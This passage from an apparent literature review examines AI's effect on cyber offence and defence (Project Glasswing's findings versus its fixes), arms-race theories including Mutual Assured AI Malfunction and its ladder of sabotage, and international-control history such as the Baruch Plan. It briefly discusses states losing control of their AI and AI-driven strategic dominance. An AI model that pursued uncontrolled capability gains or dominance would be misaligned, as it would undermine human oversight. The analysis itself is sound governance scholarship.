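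AI may so far have helped researchers more than attackers, a VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But the share of these vulnerabilities that are exploited may also be low because attackers lack time and staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that more flaws are available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If capacity is the limit, finding more flaws changes little at first. AI that carried out attacks cheaply would remove that limit, and the share could then rise quickly.

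#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it. The record of Project Glasswing suggests this assumption no longer holds. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its strongest models to find flaws in important software.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public records as of 2 November. The models had produced 37,966 findings, most of them not on Anthropic's public list. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, while 4,866 others had reached the software's maintainers but had no recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that total findings grew by almost 12,000 in two months, while recorded fixes grew by only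 15.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the gap. The larger number counts suspected flaws before anyone has checked them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. It is fairer to compare 217 with the number of flaws that maintainers knew about, roughly 4 per cent of which had a recorded fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 patched out of 5,087, or about 12 per cent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public list also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

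Even so, most of the known flaws had no confirmed fix, partly because maintainers have to check reports first. False reports take up time they could have spent on real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, he rejected 19 and rated six as minor.

Suppose, in the toy example, that both sides find 99 per cent of the ten flaws, but the defender fixes only nine in ten of those it finds before an attack. The attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from about 10 per cent to 68 per cent. Defenders reach the favourable part of the curve only if they find and fix nearly every flaw.

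The gap probably varies widely between organisations. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it controls the code and can pay for the work. A volunteer project or a small hospital cannot do that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations like the hospital, which are slow to adopt new defences while attackers improve. AI could favour defenders at the richest companies and attackers almost everywhere else, which a single balance for "cyber" would hide.

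#### More overlap, less time

The evidence also bears on Rescorla's claim that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's list in September and 1,670 in November. Some may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models, but VulnCheck had already noticed in June that some flaws were patched before Anthropic reported them.

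Garfinkel and Dafoe expected more overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find to favour defenders. This is true if defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. If they are slow, overlap helps attackers, who will probably find the same flaws before they are fixed. In the toy example where defenders find 99 per cent of flaws and fix nine in ten of those, an attacker whose tools found exactly the same flaws as the defender's would still have a 65 per cent chance of having a usable one. If defenders fixed every flaw they found immediately, the chance would be zero.

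The zero-day model leaves out attacks on flaws that already have patches. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to these flaws, and thought attackers might be using AI to work out from a patch what it repairs, which would expose defenders who have not installed it. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

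Anthropic responded by giving maintainers less time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws and 45 days for others, with exceptions for software that takes longer to repair. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers gain less from publication if they would have found the flaw anyway, but defenders gain less if they cannot fix it in time. The shorter deadline will improve security if it makes maintainers fix flaws sooner, but could weaken it if they are already working as fast as they can.

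## Is there an AI arms race? Disagreement over strategic advantage and slow diffusion

In 2026 Anthropic's models found software flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them, so having a powerful model did not quickly make most software safer. Much of the disagreement about whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race comes from a similar gap between what AI can do and what a country gains from it. Some writers think a lead in AI could turn into military dominance within months. Others expect AI to add to national power over decades, as electricity did. A third group thinks talk of a race is inaccurate and may help cause the behaviour it describes.

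### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage would depend largely on how quickly AI improved beyond human level. If a project went from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable in days or weeks, it would probably finish before any rival had started, and could gain that advantage. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at once and none would get far ahead.

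In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a national security policy on the faster possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt had chaired the American commission on AI and national security, and Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. They start from anarchy, as IR scholars do, and expect states to try to preserve their relative power.

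They distinguish two kinds of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once, but could not stop them from using nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that could stop any retaliatory strike.

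Automated AI research could lead to either. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its developer copies 10,000 times. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. At that pace, a country six months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to about five years of progress at the earlier speed.

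#### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that tried this would alarm its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. If it lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Either way, the others would have a reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

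1. Spying on a developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, since data centres are hard to protect. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

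Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The site would be visible to satellites, and China would probably not wait for the project to succeed before responding. So someone can believe that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage and still think it unwise to race for it. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have states agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer service.

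### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. This is closer to what IR scholars call preventive action than to nuclear deterrence, which relies mostly on the threat of punishment after an attack. In Powell's theory of war, a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot credibly promise restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect almost the same situation to produce stability.

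Both could be right, because the rising state in Powell's example grows stronger whatever it does, whereas a government can stop a training run. The threat of sabotage can therefore give a government a reason to hold back, but only if its rivals can see that it has done so.

Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they similarly argue that the standoff is stable only while states can observe and disrupt each other's projects. States probably can now, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to get in. They rate the risk of war in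 this scenario as high.

*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but expects it to slow AI progress, not end it. It adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Anthropic's work to protect its model weights makes theft by criminals less likely, but if every developer did the same thoroughly, states would lose their milder options for deterrence and have only violent ones left.

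Another problem with covert sabotage is that a developer may be unable to distinguish it from an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it useful that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, since this helps to hide an attack. But a developer who attributes a sabotaged run to bad luck has not been deterred from trying again, and one who mistakes an ordinary failure for Chinese sabotage may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues do want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but this is hard to combine with attacks valued mainly for going unnoticed.

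It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. An early-warning system can detect a missile launch, but no comparable event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining the thresholds is a problem with no purely technical answer.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and treats MAIM as one of many proposals that borrow from nuclear strategy. Critics often reject such comparisons because the technologies are so different. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, replies that a comparison can be useful because it exposes a difference, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. On this reading, MAIM is useful even to people who reject it, because they have to say which features of nuclear deterrence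 AI lacks.

Some IR sceptics object to the scenario itself. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, "speculative science fiction". That is a fair warning against treating one story as a forecast, but it is not evidence about how fast AI research will go once AI does most of it.

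A more specific objection is that even very advanced AI might not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. RAND's work on mobile launchers found that to destroy them, a state would need weapons close by as well as a way to find them. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would immediately create a strategic monopoly, but weaker reasons to dismiss subnuclear dominance, which does not require defeating nuclear forces.

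### The case against the arms-race label

Researchers had begun to criticise the language of racing well before MAIM. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered how researchers could respond and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Later that year, Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a contest in which any Chinese gain must be an American loss. Two of the three had worked with Dafoe, so some early critics of race talk came from the group that helped spread the structural account of AI risk.

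Others disagreed about the label "arms race" without dismissing the danger. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races rather than one between the United States and China, because AI is software with a wide range of civilian and military uses. According to Hatz, scholars now tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race".

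#### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre tried to settle the question with a definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Heather Roff's complaint that the arms-race framing misrepresents the competition between countries, and applies a test from Michael Wallace's 1979 work on arms races. Under that test, an arms race occurs when two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25.

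Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the other conditions for an arms race but not the one on spending. One estimate put US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

This argument makes a convincing case against the term "arms race", but it is less convincing about the danger. Doubling that $5 billion in a single year would have raised total military spending by less than 1 per cent, so a country could race hard on AI and still pass Wallace's test for normal behaviour. The test also leaves out private companies, which do most of the spending on AI. Scharre replies that most private investment does not go into weapons, so counting it would make "arms race" even less accurate. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry about private investment in general systems that a government could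 later put to military use.

Scharre agrees that the competition is dangerous and describes it as a security dilemma. If armies keep automating decisions to match one another's speed, people may eventually be unable to control or end the fighting. Stock markets have a similar problem with automated trading, which can produce sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator and would have to agree on a pause themselves.

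He also worries that armed forces will deploy AI before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that armed forces cut corners under pressure, but the pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so ending the race would not remove that kind of pressure.

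#### Can race talk create a race?

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms-race story misrepresents the risks from AI and creates new ones. Arbel and Tokson build on this, arguing that talk of a race can create one. In their account, American officials say they are in a race, so they invest more and regulate less. Chinese officials see the investment as a threat and respond, and the Americans take the response as proof that they were right.

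Plenty of evidence supports the American half of this. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Senators and lobbyists cited competition with China to argue against regulating American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of this language to technology companies and investors, who have promoted it in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. It discusses, among others, Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for AI dominance.

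It is harder to show that race talk caused the policy. A company that dislikes regulation has reason to oppose it with or without China, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the race may be partly an alibi. They give no example of a Chinese decision that American rhetoric prompted, and China's government had its own reasons for its 2017 plan, including AlphaGo's victory. The evidence is therefore good that race talk gives officials an excuse to accept more risk, but the claim that it creates a race between states is plausible and mostly untested.

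Arbel and Tokson also doubt that anyone could win, because AI capabilities keep accumulating and there is no finish line as there was in the space race. New knowledge also spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about how it had done this, but rivals now knew it was possible, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Companies also train their models on the answers of competitors' models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

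Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these leads depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that is hard to write down. This exception matters for AI because models depend both on ideas about training, which can spread in months, and on the ability to make the chips, which spreads much more slowly.

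### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding accepts that technology helps decide which countries become powerful, but thinks governments watch the wrong part of the process. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that diffusion, the spread of a general purpose technology through the economy, matters more than who invents it or dominates the newest industry.

The older view, known as the leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating a few important new industries, such as textiles or chemicals, and keeping most of the profits. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, describes how he tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions.

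In the first industrial revolution, Britain moved ahead because it mechanised many industries, helped by a large class of engineers, some of them trained at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had the outstanding chemical industry and many of the best scientists, but the United States gained more in productivity by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

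Germany and Japan are the most useful cases for deciding between the two theories, because the theories predict different winners. The leading-sector theory predicts better results for both countries than they achieved.

#### Skills and institutions

Ding attributes the differences mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that teach many ordinary engineers to use a new technology. A few brilliant researchers may be enough to invent a technology, but adapting it to particular factories, banks and hospitals takes thousands of competent people. He tests this explanation beyond the great powers by comparing software-engineering education and the spread of computers across a larger set of countries.

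The theory suggests that the United States has the advantage in AI. China does well on measures of invention, such as research spending, scientific papers and patents, but the United States has stronger software-engineering education, and its businesses adopt digital technology more widely. Ding therefore thinks American officials worry too much about the latest inventions leaking to China, and that they harm the United States when they turn away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers.

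The reviewers accept much of the history but question how useful it is for the future. Wei and Solingen want Ding to say in advance which training systems will work, since it is easy to call a country's institutions good after its economy has done well. Drezner objects that nobody can be sure which technologies are general purpose until they have spread. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea earlier, for example by counting the fields whose patents mention a technology. He concedes that he has not specified the exact institutions, which have changed from one revolution to the next.

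Kang raises the simpler objection that China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person, an option Japan never had. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71 per cent in the 1990s. This defends the comparison with Japan but does not fully answer Kang, because a government worried about how many ships and drones China can build may care more about total output than about productivity.

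#### Why the gains take so long

A general purpose technology spreads slowly because people have to reorganise their work around it. *Engines of Power*, in which Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces, gives the example of electric factories, where most of the productivity gains came only after owners replaced the shared system driving all their machines with a separate motor for each one. Owners had to change the whole building to benefit fully.

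The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a code editor that uses the model, and both from diffusion, when people adopt the product and then change how they work. A model's test scores measure only invention, so a country could lead on every test and still gain little from that lead.

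A reply titled *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because AI may be able to do some of the work of redesigning factories and training workers, which an electric motor could not. In their review, Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI could replace workers so quickly that it spreads mainly by being copied. A shortage of trained engineers would then hold a country back much less than it did in the past.

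### How fast does capability turn into power?

Hendrycks and Ding disagree largely about how long a country stays ahead in AI and how long it needs to turn its lead into an advantage rivals cannot undo. A lead is decisive only if it lasts longer than that conversion takes. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by no more than about 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length will make little difference if power comes from reorganising an economy over 30 years, but it could be enough if power comes from a cyberweapon that takes six weeks to prepare.

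The answer therefore probably depends on the kind of power. Attackers can use a new way of finding software flaws before the wider economy adopts it, while hospitals and volunteer projects need people to check and install the fixes. If this is true more generally, slow diffusion would delay AI's economic benefits without delaying all of its military dangers.

#### Measuring the lead

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which matter, that selecting them carefully can support almost any conclusion. Its own review finds mixed results that point to an American lead.

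Arbel and Tokson write that before o1, much of the American lead depended on access to chips, data and the money to train the largest models. After o1 revealed a new approach, competition shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate as well as follow. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits on progress, and think America's competitors may have advantages in these areas.

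The three views also lead to different judgements of American limits on chip sales to China. If the limits lengthen the American lead, people who believe in decisive strategic advantage should find that both useful and alarming, because it gives the United States more time to exploit its lead and China more reason to act first. Critics of race talk can point out that each side may cite the limits as evidence of the other's hostility or weakness. On Ding's theory, the limits may matter less than how many businesses in each country learn to use the models they already have.

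In his 2025 review of Ding's book, Drezner thought it was still unclear how much value the spread of AI was adding. Slow economic gains would fit Ding's theory, but they would not contradict Hendrycks and colleagues' view. A state could automate AI research in a few data centres while most offices worked much as before, so weak productivity figures cannot rule out a sudden military advantage.

#### What each view predicts

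The three views lead to different expectations for the next few years:

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI can bring decisive advantage | Automated research widens the gap between the leading country and its rivals. Governments take closer control of AI projects, and spying on them turns into sabotage. | AI does most AI research, but rivals still catch up within months and nobody gains a lasting military lead. |
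| Race talk is inaccurate and self-fulfilling | Each government cites the other's latest investment or restriction to justify its own. Armies and companies shorten safety tests in the name of speed. | Governments drop the language of racing but spend and regulate much as before. |
| Power comes from diffusion | The best model changes hands several times with little effect on national power. Gains appear late, and go mainly to countries with many trained users. | A country with poor training and slow adoption gains a large and lasting advantage from having the best model. |

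Evidence for the first view would be stronger if the gap widened between companies with similar numbers of chips. A widening gap alone would not confirm it, because chip controls could produce one without any automated research.

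## Can states agree to limit the competition? Research on treaties and international agencies

Writers who disagree about whether there is an AI arms race still tend to want governments to reach agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open large data centres to inspection, and Scharre wants armies to agree on ways to pause automated fighting. No authority could enforce such agreements, so states would have to want to keep them. IR scholars had spent decades studying when states keep agreements like these, and Dafoe applied their ideas to AI in his 2018 research agenda.

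### Six conditions for cooperation

Cooperation often begins with norms, which are shared understandings of what is unacceptable and how others will respond to it. Norms can arise without a signed agreement, but they tend to be crude. States may then sign treaties, at first usually weak ones between two countries or within a region. Later they may set up institutions whose staff can settle unclear cases and check compliance.

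Dafoe conjectured that six conditions would make agreement on very powerful AI more likely, and compared AI with other subjects of international agreement:

| Condition | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see large gains from agreement and little to gain by acting alone | Could be favourable, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Could be favourable, because China and the West got on better than the rivals in other arms races |
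| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| Anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| A state that is cheated loses little | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
| States have few other reasons to cheat | Unfavourable |

Cheating does less harm if the cheater needs a long time to benefit, if the technology favours defence, or if nobody expects the next few years' systems to change much. Jervis had made a similar point about the security dilemma.

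The judgement about trust is less plausible now that the United States has restricted chip sales to China and the two countries have escalated a trade war. But some of the conditions can partly make up for others. Two governments that distrust each other can still reach an agreement if each expects to catch the other cheating in time to respond, which makes verification especially important for AI.

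### Four kinds of international agency

States could also hand some of the work to an outside body. Dafoe described four models, each stronger than the one before:

1. A safety agency sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. He thought this was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
2. The agency also checks compliance, rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions. He compared this to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.
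3. The agency is strong enough to enforce its own rulings.
4. The agency controls the dangerous technology itself. For AI, this would mean a global development project with a monopoly on strategically important systems, largely outside the great powers' control.

The fourth model would remove much of the commitment problem, because no state would hold the technology it had promised not to misuse. It would also require the great powers to give up a lot and to trust that nobody could capture the agency. Dafoe asked what might persuade them, and how to keep the agency from becoming totalitarian. American officials had proposed a similar model for nuclear technology in 1946.

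### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. Waqar Zaidi had already written about interwar and wartime proposals for international control of aviation. They cite the Lawfare essay on structural risk when explaining why such technologies may be hard to govern, so the structural framing helped shape the Oxford group's questions. But Dafoe co-wrote both works, so the citation is weak evidence that the framing attracted anyone new.

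The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research office, proposed doing this in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

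In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer produced a more radical plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would end up with all of them if the authority collapsed.

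Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented an altered version in June. He wanted to return mining and refining to private industry, punish violators swiftly, and abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto stay. In December ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

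#### Why international control failed

One obstacle was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources but let the United States keep its bombs until the last step and make more in the meantime. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan required it to show both cards before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite problem, because the United States would have disarmed first.

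Zaidi and Dafoe describe another obstacle, the transparency-security trade-off, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors who saw enough of a country to rule out a secret bomb programme would also learn where to attack that country. Suppose the United States needed inspectors to see 80 per cent of the relevant Soviet sites before it felt safe, but the Soviet Union thought that anything above 40 per cent would expose it to attack. No level of inspection would then suit both, even if both preferred a treaty to an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe found it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied the two governments in 1946.

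Neither government was eager for control, either. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and expected to stay ahead for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe complained that Baruch had distorted a serious plan. Baruch made agreement harder and fixated on the veto, which mattered little because other states could act as they liked once someone broke the treaty. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. Success might have required equal military strength, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried far more about a long arms race.

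#### Lessons from the attempt

Zaidi and Dafoe are more encouraging about how far a radical idea can get. Less than a year after Hiroshima, international control of the atomic bomb was official American policy. Memories of the war and fear of another helped, as did the scientists who campaigned for international control. Some hawks supported it too. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, changed his mind after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets, but support of this kind was also easy to lose.

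The scientists had influence, but they spent much of 1946 fighting to keep American atomic energy under civilian control, which left them less time to examine the international plans. Secrecy made both governments' decisions worse and gave each more reason to distrust the other.

Cooperation also carried risks. Talks might have revealed how few bombs the United States had, only 13 at the end of 1947. But the alternatives could be violent. Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war.

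All this comes from one episode, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn from the many decisions along the way and put less weight on the final outcome.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology, while companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. Other states can detect a nuclear test more easily than a new AI system. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to two cities, but the dangers of advanced AI may stay theoretical until it is too late to plan for them. A more hopeful difference is that today's great powers know more about each other, and have more in common, than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

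Hatz reviews work on the nuclear analogy and finds that the IAEA is often used as a model for an AI agency, but that most analyses stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Governments also lack the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz draws lessons from such differences, but also values the analogy because it supplies precise terms for describing rivalry and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The history of 1946 shows that officials may consider a radical plan, not that they will adopt one, so this last benefit is easy to overstate. The review also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail, which made it less likely to include writers who think the comparison is a waste of time.

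In their review, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The superpowers could agree on the NPT because by then each could destroy the other, and both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

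### Limits on military AI

States could start with something narrower than a treaty on all AI. In a 2019 article, Matthijs Maas used the history of nuclear weapons to ask whether arms control could work for military AI.

The main difficulty is checking compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software. Hatz writes that Maas and others looked for methods that depend less on formal verification, such as norms, openness about military forces and communities of experts. Such communities helped to spread the idea of nuclear arms control before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Scharre and a co-author later proposed that states limit only narrow, clearly defined capabilities that they want to restrict and can.

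These proposals are modest, but so were many successful arms-control agreements. They leave most of the competition unrestricted, because an army can later use a general-purpose model that was trained for commercial use.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to pursue them and in return get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build the bomb, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager use a formal model to ask whether the leader in a technology race could offer a rival a similar bargain.

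The leader could not simply pay the laggard to stay out, because neither side could trust the other to keep the deal. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race, and the laggard would foresee this. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing, so the pact can hold without outside enforcement. The leader also shares technology it has already tested, which lets the laggard avoid some of the leader's mistakes. In extensions of the model, such pacts can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

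The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard affects whether a deal is possible. If early AI systems bring small benefits, the leader may be able to keep the laggard out of the race when it is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and winning the race is worth a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain, though sometimes not so close that the laggard would rather race. AI is already very profitable, so the second case seems closer to the present. In that case, under the model, holding a rival back could prevent a deal, since a leader that gets too far ahead may no longer have a reason to make one.

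The bargain would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power. Some critics think even assistance with civilian nuclear power spread weapons technology, and the line between civilian and military AI is much less clear. Stafford and Trager also assume in their basic model that both sides can measure research, and leave open how they would do so in practice. An agreement might, for instance, require the leader to hand over everything it had discovered before a certain date.

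### One agency or many

How to design an international agency is a separate question from whether rival states would obey it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare a single central body with several smaller ones. Cihon and Maas belonged to the Oxford centre.

A central body can have considerable power. WTO rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Separate agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but it encouraged companies to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Small countries and charities can also more easily afford to attend one organisation's meetings than those of a dozen.

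But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. Talks about a new technology tend to go especially badly when a few states have far more at stake than the rest or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

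A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one could be worse than a patchwork because it might block better attempts. They expected the patchwork to last for the time being, and recommended monitoring whether its parts began to coordinate.

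*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) offers a more specific design, which Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Members could ban imports of any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country.

A country would then have a commercial reason to meet the standards, even though the organisation had no power to punish it. But the threat would be weaker if either the United States or China stayed out, because a ban on everything made with its AI would be very expensive for the countries that imposed it. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it could reduce the pressure on companies to cut corners without doing much about military rivalry. Trager and Kreps had both been visitors at GovAI, which makes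 the proposal a fairly clear example of what recruiting IR scholars could add to the field.

### Verification, relative gains and mistrust

Sceptics can accept that all these designs are sensible and still doubt that rivals would agree to them. AI consists largely of software that changes quickly, is hard to interpret, and has many developers and uses. An inspector who found a large model might not be able to tell how its owner intended to use it.

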